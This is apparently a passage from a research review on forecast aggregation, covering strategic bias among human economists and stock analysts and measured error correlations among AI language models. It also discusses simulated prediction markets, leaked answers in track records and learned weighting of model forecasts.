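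The *Journal* prints each economist's name and employer beside the forecast, and more recently it has also discussed how accurate the previous forecasts were. Yet most of the economists predicted interest rates and the yen less accurately than a random walk. Publicity can't make prices easier to predict, but an economist who cared only about accuracy could have matched the random walk by forecasting no change. Clients would have little reason to consult an economist who made that forecast every six months.

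### Overreaction in an anonymous survey

Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, found signs that forecasters in the Philadelphia survey also try to stand out instead of giving their honest forecasts, even though the survey hides their names.

Gemmi and Valchev test how economists revise their forecasts. If an economist raises her growth forecast from 2% to 3%, and growth in such cases averages 2.7%, she has revised too far. If she were honest and used her information well, nobody could predict her errors from her revisions. Gemmi and Valchev also include the average forecast from the previous survey, which every forecaster has. This lets them measure reactions to shared information separately from reactions to whatever else the individual has learned or worked out.

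Gemmi and Valchev found that economists reacted too strongly to their own information and moved too little towards the group, which is the opposite of what herding would produce. For each extra point by which an economist raised her forecast of GDP growth three quarters ahead, the outcome tended to be 0.34 points lower relative to her new forecast. If the previous survey's average was one point above her own previous forecast, the outcome tended to be 0.57 points above her new one. The underreaction to the group's average was clear for all 15 economic variables studied, and the overreaction to individual information was clear for 12.

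In the model they use to explain this, a forecaster wants a small error but also wants to be far from the average forecast. Suppose she has three equally reliable sources: an old expectation that everyone shares, a new public statistic and her own private estimate. An honest forecaster gives each a third of the weight. Gemmi and Valchev measure the wish to stand out on a scale where 0 means none, and their estimates average about 0.7. At that strength, their formula gives the private estimate 62.5% of the weight and the other two sources about 19% each. If each source has an error variance of 1, the effects are:

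| | Honest forecasts | Forecasters who want to stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of one forecast | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Squared error of a very large crowd's average | 0.22 | 0.07 |

As in the winner-take-all contest, exaggeration makes each forecast less accurate but the average more accurate. For real GDP growth, Gemmi and Valchev estimate that the survey average has a squared error of 0.78, compared with 1.14 if everyone had reported honestly. They also estimate that the reported forecasts differ from one another more than twice as much as the underlying beliefs do. These figures come from a model in which forecasters are rational and all of their bias comes from the motive to exaggerate.

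Gemmi and Valchev then applied the test to forecasts that should be free of the motive. Federal Reserve staff prepare the Greenbook forecasts for the Fed's policy meetings. The staff have no clients to attract, and the Fed keeps the forecasts secret for five years. For 8 of the 11 variables, the Greenbook forecasts showed neither bias. Two categories of government spending showed both, and consumer prices showed underreaction to the survey's average. But there is only one Greenbook forecast for each date, so the estimates are imprecise. For real GDP, the estimated underreaction was 0.22 with a standard error of 0.18, which doesn't rule out a bias nearly as large as the private economists' 0.57.

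### One forecast for every audience

Industry experts suggested that economists may try to stand out even in an anonymous survey because they reuse forecasts prepared for public release. Gemmi and Valchev support this explanation with a European Central Bank questionnaire that asked participants in the bank's own anonymous survey whether they prepared a new forecast for it. More than 90% in 2008 and more than 80% in 2013 said they sent their latest existing forecast. Gemmi and Valchev add that individual forecasters also overreact in the Blue Chip survey, which isn't anonymous.

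This evidence is indirect because the bank surveyed European forecasters, and the latest available forecast could be one that an institution prepared for its own managers and never published. But if most American economists also submit their latest available forecast, hiding their names in one survey doesn't free them from a reputation they maintain elsewhere. This practice would also make named and anonymous surveys look alike even if publicity heavily distorted both. A finding of no difference would therefore be weak evidence that publicity is harmless.

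### Noise that looks like strategy

Some differences between forecasts are noise, such as typing errors, rounding or hasty judgements. Gemmi and Valchev discuss an objection by Juodis and Kučinskas (2023) that noise can make forecasters appear to overreact. If a slip makes an economist's new forecast 0.4 points too high, it adds 0.4 to her revision and also makes the outcome fall 0.4 points further below her forecast. She then appears to have revised too far upward, although she didn't overreact to anything.

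Gemmi and Valchev reply that their results hardly change when they remove extreme forecasts more strictly. That deals with typing errors but not with small, routine errors, which can produce both of their main results. Suppose all economists have the same honest forecast, and each adds a new random error every quarter.

1. An economist's revision is the real news, plus her new slip, minus her old one.
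2. The gap between her previous forecast and the group's average shows what her old slip was.
3. The revision and the gap together therefore reveal the sum of the real news and her new slip.
4. When this sum is high, part of it is probably a slip, so the outcome will tend to be below her forecast.

If slips vary as much as real news does, the test gives coefficients of −0.5 for the revision and 0.5 for the gap, even though nobody in the example wants to stand out. Gemmi and Valchev found the same signs, with coefficients averaging −0.46 and 0.73 across the 15 variables. Such simple noise would make the two coefficients equal in size, so it probably isn't the whole explanation, but it could be a large part of it.

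It could also help explain the Greenbook result. Many economists produce the Greenbook together, and their individual errors can cancel out before they settle on a number.

The economist Michael Clements has pointed out that noise can also look like herding. Suppose a mistake puts someone's forecast 0.4 points above the average. Her next forecast will probably be closer to the average, because she is unlikely to make the same mistake twice. A test that looks for moves towards the last published average would treat this as herding, while the revision test would treat it as exaggeration.

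Running an AI agent several times on the same question and documents shows how much its answers vary by chance. Researchers can't do the same with an economist, because she would remember her earlier forecast. They should measure this variation in AI agents before testing them for herding or exaggeration.

### Stock analysts whose names disappeared

Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings for brokerages, which may also want business from those companies. Hong and Kubik found in *Analyzing the Analysts* that accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious brokerage, so being named gives analysts a reason to take care. But among equally accurate analysts, the optimistic ones had better careers. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, for analysts covering shares that their employer had underwritten.

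Thomson Reuters, which distributes analysts' forecasts to investors, switched some of its research to anonymous publication. In *Anonymous Forecasts*, Lin and co-authors Qiang Cheng, Tian Deng and Sterling Huang compared analysts who became anonymous with those who did not. After the switch, the anonymous analysts' forecasts were less optimistic and more accurate than those of their named colleagues. The effect was stronger for analysts who were hard to identify from other sources, as one would expect if anonymity caused it. Lin and co-authors conclude that brokerages put less pressure on anonymous analysts to please clients.

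The effect was also stronger at brokerages that had no investment-banking relationship with the company. A brokerage with such a relationship has more reason to want a flattering forecast, but it knows which analyst wrote the forecast even when the public doesn't, so hiding the name from investors may not protect the analyst from the brokerage.

This evidence is more direct than the economists' surveys because it follows analysts through a change in who could see their names. But the change was not random. According to *Selective Information Channels for Investment Research* (2018), brokerages can decide whether Thomson Reuters identifies their analysts. A brokerage that chose to hide names may have changed other things at the same time, such as how it paid or supervised its analysts.

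The anonymity was also incomplete, if the switch is the one that *Good-Bye I/B/E/S (or Not?)* (Law, 2023) describes. Thomson Reuters began removing analysts' identities from its I/B/E/S database in January 2017, before the announced date of October 2018. By August 2021, the removals affected 21% of annual earnings forecasts for companies outside the United States and less than 1% of those for American companies. Law identified the analysts behind about 56% of the anonymised forecasts by using a file of stock recommendations from the same provider. Total anonymity might therefore have a larger effect than this switch did, and the results may not apply to analysts of American companies.

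Asking forecasters to explain themselves could reduce bias without hiding any names. *Selective Information Channels* compared earnings forecasts made for 140 companies between 2000 and 2011 in I/B/E/S with those in a more expensive Thomson Reuters service. The forecasts in the expensive service, which each came with a full research report, were less biased and more accurate. The study's explanation is that a biased number is hard to defend in a detailed report to clients who will stop paying if they notice. It also acknowledges that writing the report may teach the analyst more about the company.

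### When the average removes the distortion

Averaging removes much more of the distortion from economists' forecasts than from stock analysts' forecasts. Economists who exaggerate their private views do so in different directions, so much of the exaggeration cancels. But if every analyst adds 5 cents to their forecast of a company's earnings per share to please its managers, the average is 5 cents too high, however many analysts there are. Recalibration could remove a constant 5-cent bias, but if the bias depended on which brokerages did business with the company, an aggregator would need to know more about the analysts.

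Chen and Jiang found in *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information* that stock analysts also give their private information too much weight when forecasting earnings, especially when their forecast is more favourable than the average. Because this exaggeration is greater in favourable forecasts, averaging can remove only part of it.

Reputation may sometimes make an analyst's forecasts more useful in a group average than alone. BusinessThink's *How reputation affects the quality of analysts’ earnings forecasts* describes research finding that winners of a prestigious industry award rely less than other analysts on companies' own earnings guidance, which makes their forecasts somewhat less accurate but more informative. If most other analysts repeat the company's guidance, a slightly less accurate forecast based on separate research could still improve the average.

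### Names removed after the fact

Selective anonymity can also falsify a track record. A study whose abstract appears on the finance website Daily Speculations examined stock recommendations whose analysts' names were removed after publication. Bold recommendations and those of senior and award-winning analysts were more likely to become anonymous. Buy recommendations that later became anonymous had performed worse than the others, by up to 11 percentage points a year. Analysts whose records looked better as a result had better careers between 2003 and 2005 than their true records and abilities justified.

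An aggregator that weighted analysts by the altered records would have given some of them too much influence. It could avoid this by saving its own copy of each forecast on arrival, along with the contributor's label. A platform for AI agents would need to do the same if operators could delete or rename accounts with poor records.

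## How far AI models make the same mistakes

Averaging the forecasts of many AI agents helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Researchers have measured how similar those errors are on exam questions, numerical estimates, world events and share prices. Most of the reported correlations between different models range from about 0.4 to 0.96. The highest come from tasks whose outcomes depend partly on chance, where the usual calculation overstates how similar the forecasters are.

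### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They considered only questions that both models got wrong, because two good models will agree on most right answers. The answers came from two public leaderboards, one run by Stanford University and one by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

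| | Hugging Face | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same answer when both models are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |

On the Hugging Face questions, two models from the same developer agreed about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same architecture (basic network design) agreed about 8 points more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. The regression implies that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 5 points more often on the Hugging Face questions and 13 points more often on Stanford's.

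Developers' names don't always show which models are closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them. An aggregator that grouped forecasts by developer would have counted these two models' forecasts as separate opinions.

Even independent errors can coincide more often than random guesses would, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong answers, and of the people who err, 70% choose one and 15% choose each of the other two. Two people who err independently will then choose the same wrong answer 53.5% of the time (0.7² + 2 × 0.15²), compared with 33% if they guessed at random. Some of the 60% may therefore reflect how tempting the wrong answers were.

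Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that adjusts for accuracy, called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is that of two unrelated models with the same accuracy, whose wrong answers fall evenly on the wrong options. Suppose two models are each right on 60% of four-option questions. If they were unrelated, they would agree on 0.6² + 0.4²/3, or 41%. If they actually agree on 60%, CAPA is 0.32. (The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it also registers how confident the models are.)

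Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. Similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, so they concluded that question difficulty doesn't explain the trend.

Question difficulty may still explain much of the overall correlation. Models that independently get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will look correlated. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards (Nikhil Garg also worked on the original study). When they adjusted for each question's estimated difficulty, the correlations shrank greatly, and some became slightly negative.

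But this correction can hide real shared errors. It estimates a question's difficulty from how many models fail it, so a misconception shared by all the models just makes the question count as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the errors seemed unrelated, and correlations appeared only as they added other developers' models. On the Hugging Face data, models clustered more by maker and family than by overall accuracy, which is stronger evidence of shared error.

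If an aggregator can use only these models, it may not matter which explanation is right, because averaging can't correct an answer that they all get wrong. The explanation matters if the aggregator could recruit a different kind of forecaster, who might avoid a misconception peculiar to these models but would still fail on a question that is hard for everyone.

### Ten copies in a market

Copies of one model are the extreme case. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten agents traded in a simulated market with an automated market maker. All ten ran on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta. Each trial had 50 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

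The agents traded in random order, three times per question. An agent saw the current prices, chose an answer and stated its confidence. If its confidence exceeded the price, a fixed rule set its bet to a share of its money equal to the difference, so an agent that was 90% confident in an answer priced at 60 cents bet 30% of what it had. Every agent started with $100 and carried its gains and losses from one question to the next.

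The errors of two honest agents had a correlation of 0.70, so by the effective-number formula ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The market was right about 68% of the time, no better than a single agent's 70.2%. Adding agents didn't improve accuracy, which stayed between 66.0% and 69.6% with 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents. The effective number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48.

Accounts kept their wealth from one question to the next, so agents that had been right could move the price more. This track-record weighting was not enough to correct the group's mistakes. When the agents were copies of one model, a richer agent had probably just been luckier than the others and was likely to share their next mistake. Begin and colleagues did not run a market that reset everyone's money after each question, so it is unclear whether the weighting helped slightly, had no effect or did harm.

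Seeing the price could also have made the agents more alike, but this was probably a minor cause. When copies of the same model answered separately, without a market, their errors still had a correlation of 0.59 for Llama, 0.61 for Qwen2.5, 0.68 for GLM-4 and 0.83 for Mistral. Between model families, the correlation was 0.40. Ten agents with that correlation would be worth about 2.2 independent ones.

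Begin and colleagues blame much of the correlation on preference training, in which a developer shows a model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the preferred one. They compared saved versions of three models from just before and just after this step. (8B and 70B mean 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.)

| Model | Error correlation before | Error correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
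|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8B | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's version of Llama 3, 8B | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The Princeton model was close to guessing before the training, and guesses vary at random, so its low starting correlation means little. The Tulu models provide good evidence that preference training causes copies of one model to err together.

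The training also made each copy more accurate, so it doesn't necessarily make a group of copies worse. If the share of agents that choose an answer is taken as the group's probability for it, a very large group's Brier score is the squared error rate plus the product of the error correlation, the error rate and the accuracy. Calculated from the table, this score worsened from 0.25 to 0.29 for the smaller Tulu model and improved from 0.20 to 0.18 for the larger one.

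Begin and colleagues also told some agents to work out the right answer and bet against it. They compared the market with a debate, in which agents read each other's answers and reasons before answering again.

| Honest agents | Adversarial agents | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

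Debate did better when at least half the agents were honest, and the market did better when most were not. Each figure comes from three to five trials, and only the last row shows a clear difference. The market probably did better with mostly dishonest agents because a trader pays more for each extra share as they push the price further from where it was, while a debater can make a misleading argument without paying anything.

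In another version, adversaries did not bet when the price of the right answer was already above 65 cents. With two honest agents and eight adversaries, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.2%. Begin and colleagues take this as a sign that markets deter manipulation. However, their software used the true answer to apply the rule, and a real adversary might not know that answer. The agents were also overconfident and made very large bets, which exaggerates the effect.

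### The same error thirty times

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 15 models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions before the agents had any contact. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer of 1 million has an error of 2 if the correct answer is 10,000.

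They split each error into two parts, the model's average error on that question and the amount by which the individual answer's error differed from that average. Combining answers from one model can remove only the second part.

For the median model, the average error on each question made up 91% of the error variance. A team of thirty agents running the same model therefore had only 1.7% less error than a single agent, and the largest reduction for any model was 5.4%. If the answers had scattered evenly around the truth, thirty agents would have had 74% to 79% less error.

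The agents did not influence each other. On any one question, the variation in one agent's forecasts did not help predict the variation in another's. Their errors were correlated only across questions, because each model's forecasts were consistently too high on some questions and too low on others.

Different models were often wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. All 15 tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Even after removing this trend and limiting the influence of extreme questions, the average errors of two models had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike, unlike in Kim and colleagues' data. A mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than those models' own teams on average, but it didn't beat the best model's team.

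These were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, run without extended reasoning. The results may not apply to frontier models, which could work through such a problem at length or look up the quantities.

### When the outcome is part of the error

Unlike exam questions, forecasting questions have answers that nobody can know for certain in advance. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models' errors, defined as the forecast minus the outcome, had correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs of models, an average of 0.77. The paper puts the effective number of forecasters at about 1.3, but the formula gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2.

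Both figures are hard to interpret because every model's error is measured against the same outcome, which can make errors highly correlated even when forecasters share no mistake. For example, if every event has a true chance of 70% and two forecasters each report 70% plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, their errors have a correlation of about 0.95, and the formula counts the pair as 1.02 forecasters.

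Yet averaging a large group like them would remove all the noise and leave a perfect forecast of 70%. The effective number is low because averaging can improve the expected Brier score only from 0.22 to 0.21, the best expected score possible.

Chance alone probably doesn't account for Spiro's result. The Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions, while the models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. So at most about half of the models' squared error came from surprises that the community could not have foreseen either. The rest includes shared mistakes, but also errors from lacking news that the community had read, since the models' prompt contained only the question and some background.

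All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A correlation does not reflect a constant bias like this, and averaging the three models would not remove it.

Some answers may have been in the models' training data. Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions that all three models answered correctly and with near certainty, and found a correlation of 0.78. But this filter also removes easy questions, and it keeps questions whose answers were in the training data of only one or two models.

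It is safer to use questions that resolved after the models' training ended. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested 15 models on 94 such questions. The accuracy gap between leading commercial models and small ones was 8.9% on these questions, compared with 35.8% on data that included older ones. If leaked answers can distort accuracy this much, they can also distort error correlations, because a model that has seen the answer no longer makes the same mistakes as the others.

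*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) reports the highest correlation. From February to November 2026, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek gave daily Buy or Sell recommendations on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology. A Buy was right if the price had risen about a month later. In the 177 cases where all three made a recommendation and the result was known, their errors had a correlation of 0.96, for an effective number of 1.03 independent models. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for a majority of independent voters with the same individual accuracy.

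The shared outcome explains nearly all of this correlation. More than 95% of the three-way recommendations were unanimous Buys, so in those cases all three forecasters were right if the price rose and wrong if it fell. Their errors would be perfectly correlated even if they had chosen Buy for different reasons.

The models share a preference for buying, so a vote among them adds little. But Zhang did not count advice to hold as a recommendation, so the comparison left out any case where one model chose Hold and another chose Sell. DeepSeek chose Sell in 27.5% of its recommendations and Claude in only 1.8%, which suggests they disagreed more often than the three-way figures imply.

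Forecasts and errors can be correlated even when models don't share a flaw. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) reports correlations of 0.38 to 0.70 between the return forecasts of different AI frameworks, and cautions that these partly reflect shared assets and market conditions. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that many frontier models made highly correlated forecasts, but that Grok 4 differed more from the rest, which made it especially useful in combinations.

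### Are models more alike than people?

Spiro compares the models' 0.77 with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, from a 2014 study by Mannes and co-authors. The two figures come from different questions, so the gap between them is weak evidence of a difference between people and models. Human experts' errors can be just as correlated when the same surprise affects them all. The economists in the Philadelphia Fed's survey had error correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for growth.

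In a fair comparison, people and models should answer the same questions at the same time, preferably with access to the same news. The comparison should also correct for how difficult or unpredictable each question was. Otherwise, inaccurate forecasters can look independent. In the 70% example, doubling the noise to a standard deviation of 0.2 lowers the error correlation from 0.95 to 0.84, even though it only makes the forecasters less accurate.

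One possible correction uses covariances instead of correlations. On a given set of questions, the unpredictable part of the outcomes adds the same amount to the error covariance of every pair of forecasters, human or AI. Subtracting the average covariance of the human pairs from that of the AI pairs removes this shared amount. The difference shows whether the models share more avoidable error than people do.

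*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) uses data suitable for studying shared mistakes. Both human experts and AI models made forecasts for its 181 questions, which come from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test.

### Where shared errors come from

Models may make the same mistakes because they learned from much the same text, because developers train them in similar ways, or because they read the same documents before forecasting. These causes need different remedies, and researchers have tested some of the causes much better than others.

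None of these studies tested the effect of shared training text directly, which would require models trained on deliberately different collections. Spiro provides some indirect evidence. Across five topics, the models' average biases had a correlation of 0.87 with those of Metaculus forecasters before ChatGPT's release. The models may well have absorbed these biases from human writing. But five topics are very few, and the correlation was −0.28 for questions that resolved after the release.

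Begin and colleagues showed experimentally that preference training makes copies of one model more alike, but they did not show that it makes one developer's model more like another's. The only evidence on that comes from comparisons of existing models. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions than among those without that training, perhaps because developers use similar instruction data.

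In the same study, the instruction-trained version of Falcon Mamba, a model with an unusual architecture, had a CAPA of 0.07 with Llama, compared with 0.17 for a Falcon model of the standard design. A different architecture may therefore reduce shared mistakes, but this is a single example, and the two Falcon models still had a CAPA of 0.11 with each other.

An operator can make copies of a model less correlated by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced the error correlation between copies of Llama from 0.85 to 0.54, while accuracy fell from 71.2% to 69.3%. But a higher temperature adds no knowledge, and in the Fermi study it made the answers more varied but changed the teams' error by about 1% at most. Begin and colleagues also gave ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, which lowered the correlation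 from 0.60 to 0.44 without clearly improving the market's accuracy.

Shared documents are the easiest cause to test, because the operator can decide what each agent reads. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's error as a weighted sum of errors from documents that everyone reads and errors from documents that only that agent reads. If the two kinds of error are equally variable, the correlation between agents' errors is 0.5 when shared documents get half of the weight, 0.84 when they get 70%, and 1 when they get all of it. The formula assumes that errors from different documents are independent. But copies of one model may misread different documents in the same way, and Li and colleagues note that dividing the documents among agents then helps less.

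To test whether shared evidence causes shared error, researchers had agents running on the same model discuss 250 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Discussion improved the forecasts much more when each agent had some documents of its own than when all the agents had read the same ones. This result supports the idea, but private documents also gave the agents new information to share, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

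## Weighting AI forecasts by which model made them

Early research on crowds of AI models weighted every model equally. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, put 31 yes-or-no questions to 12 language models and took the median answer to each. The median beat a benchmark that used no information, and its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people in a three-month forecasting tournament. The study ruled out a medium-sized difference in accuracy between the two crowds, but not a smaller one. The models also tended to favour yes, as people do, and taking the median doesn't remove a bias that the models share.

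In a second study, forecasts by GPT-4 and Claude 2 became 17% to 28% more accurate when the models revised them after seeing the median human forecast. Simply averaging the human and machine forecasts was even more accurate.

Some human crowds are harder for AI models to match than others. Douven compared 15 models with Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The models answered from memory, so the fair comparison was with the market price on the date the newest model's training ended. On 208 questions, that price had a Brier score of 0.132, while the unweighted average of the models' forecasts scored 0.266. Douven's explanation is that the tournament forecasters were volunteers who each answered once, while Manifold's traders could react to news and to each other.

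An aggregator that knows which model made each forecast can choose which models to ask and how much weight to give each one.

### Which models to ask

An operator with a budget of five forecasts per question has to decide which models should make them. Aitchison and colleagues tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models with at most three from any one model. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with extra training in forecasting. All five used the same software to gather evidence, then forecast 113 Metaculus questions that resolved between May and July 2025.

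The best split used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok 4. To measure how much each model added, the researchers removed it and found the best split of the remaining four. They used a score on which always forecasting 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, and removing the specially trained model lowered it by about 0.6. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because either could replace the other.

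Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. It resembled the outsider among nine copies in the earlier example, except that it was about as accurate as the rest.

The sizes of these contributions are uncertain. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best split on the same 113 questions that they used to score it. Removing a model narrows the choice of splits from 101 to 40, so no model's contribution can be negative under this method. They give no confidence intervals and regard the order of the contributions as more reliable than their sizes. They work for Mantic, a forecasting company with a commercial interest in showing that mixed and specially trained models forecast well.

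### Learned weights against a poor average

Douven used two methods to learn a weight for each of the 15 models. The simpler one, logistic regression, multiplies each model's probability by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total back to a probability. The other was a small neural network. Douven trained both on 160 older questions, then used them to forecast 94 that had resolved after all 15 models finished training.

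| Forecast | Brier score | On the right side of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 15 models | 0.313 | 51% |
| Neural network | 0.264 | 61% |
| Learned linear weights | 0.241 | 57% |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | – |

The linear weights improved the score by 0.072, but most of that gain came from correcting the plain average, which was right about half the time and far too confident. A constant forecast of 50%, which requires no knowledge of the questions, would have improved the score by 0.063, only 0.009 less than the weights did.

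Moving the plain average towards 50% would have achieved most of the improvement without identifying the models, but that last 0.009 did depend on knowing them. The plain average could not distinguish events that happened from events that didn't. Given one of each, it assigned the higher probability to the event that happened only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Recalibration can't restore information that the average has lost. The linear weights ranked the two events correctly 63% of the time.

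The linear weights beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so their overall improvement must have come mainly from avoiding some very bad forecasts.

Douven then found that the size of a model's weight had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the independence of its errors and −0.075 with its accuracy. Nine of the fifteen weights were negative, which can also happen with covariance weights when forecasters' errors are similar.

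These correlations are based on the size of each weight regardless of sign, so a model with a strongly negative weight counts as important. With only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 or more in either direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The figures suggest that independence mattered more than accuracy but don't establish it.

A simple formula did almost as well as the full set of weights. It subtracts Claude Haiku 4.5's probability from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference to a probability. It scored 0.243 on the 94 questions, although Douven's software had used 48 of them to find the formula. Its output always lies between 27% and 73%, because the difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. Some of its success therefore came from staying close to 50% on questions that were very hard for the models.

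### Track records that contain the answers

Weights learned from old questions can be misleading if a model read the answers during training. Suppose two models would each be right on about 60% of open questions, and an aggregator tests them on last year's questions. One model's training ended before any of those questions resolved. The other model's training data include news reports that answer half of them, and it gets 90% of that half right. It therefore scores about 75% overall, compared with about 60% for the first model, so the aggregator gives it more weight even though it has no advantage on next year's questions.

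Douven found this pattern in all 11 models that could be checked. GPT-5.2 was right on 78% of the questions that resolved before its training ended and 51% of the later ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 70% and 44%.

The models' ranking changed too. Claude Opus 4.6 came second on the original set of 208 questions and ninth on the 94 clean ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose training ended in 2023, rose from fourteenth to sixth. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.53, even though the two sets shared 48 questions. Some of the change is probably luck, since 94 questions are too few to rank 15 models reliably.

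The 160 questions from which Douven learned the weights are the ones whose answers some models were most likely to know already. This probably made the weights worse, because they are based on the models' errors on those questions. Douven leaves open whether questions whose answers no model knew would have produced similar weights.

An aggregator can avoid the problem by counting only forecasts it received before the outcome was known. Lasting accounts have this advantage because their records build up from live forecasts. A record that an operator produces by running a model on old questions deserves much less trust, and if the model can search the web, the answers can leak in that way too.

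### How the winning pair won

Peng and colleagues asked whether two weaker models could together beat a stronger one. They sorted 70 forecasters from ForecastBench into 16 overlapping groups, each with at least 1,000 questions that all its members had answered. They randomly split each group's questions into equal training and test sets, then compared the model with the best test score against every pair of the other models in the group. To combine a pair's forecasts, they multiplied each model's probability by a coefficient learned from the training questions and added the results.

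At least one pair matched or beat the strongest model in 11 of the 16 groups. But Peng and colleagues also chose the winning pair by its test score, and each group had between 15 and 136 pairs. Only 28% of all 1,121 pairs matched or beat the strongest model, and only 6% did with a plain average instead of learned coefficients.

Someone who picked a weaker pair at random would therefore usually have done worse than the strongest model. However, the researchers also identified the strongest model from its test score, so nobody could have been sure in advance which model it was. Choosing the pair and the model by their test scores makes both look better than they should. It would be cleaner to choose both using the training questions.

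The learned coefficients beat a plain average of the same two models' forecasts for 85% of pairs. Part of this improvement came from recalibration, which was possible because the coefficients didn't have to add up to 1. In one group of older models, the best pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a coefficient of 0.45, and Mistral Large, with 0.23. Their probabilities were generally too high, and the coefficients corrected for this by turning two forecasts of 70% into a combined forecast of 48%.

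The best pair's coefficients added up to less than 0.8 in each of the five groups where pairs improved most clearly on the strongest model. They added up to about 1 in the groups with the newest models, so lowering every forecast could bring little further improvement there.

Peng and colleagues tested this explanation by recalibrating each weaker model separately. The best recalibrated model matched or beat the strongest model in 7 groups, but it matched or beat the best pair in only 2. Combining models therefore seems to provide a benefit that recalibration doesn't. However, the comparison favours the pairs, because a group with 17 weaker models offers 136 pairs to choose from. The researchers also did not correct the strongest model's forecasts.

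Some ForecastBench questions come in related groups, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities or only in the first. The random split in the main analysis could put one question from a group in the training set and another in the test set. It also put questions from the same months in both sets, so the test doesn't measure how well the coefficients would work on later events.

Using more models made little difference. With two models, some combination of weaker models matched or beat the strongest in 11 groups, compared with 12 groups with three models and 11 with four or five.

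### More runs or more models

Even without track records, an aggregator can benefit from knowing which models it is using, because it can make sure to ask different ones. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight estimation questions, such as how much it would cost to rebuild New York's subway. They averaged 30 answers from each model, then collected ten more from each and averaged those 30 together.

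The mixed group had the smallest error on three questions, Gemini on three and Claude on two. The mixed group's average error over all eight questions was 22%, compared with 29% for GPT-5, 32% for Claude and 61% for Gemini. Mixing therefore helped mainly by reducing the risk of relying on the wrong model.

Much of this advantage comes from one question, about the subway. Gemini's average answer was about five times the correct figure of $450 billion, and its answers varied so widely that a few enormous ones must have raised the average. The mixed group's answers varied much less, so its ten new answers from Gemini evidently included nothing as extreme. With another draw of answers, the mixed group might have done worse.

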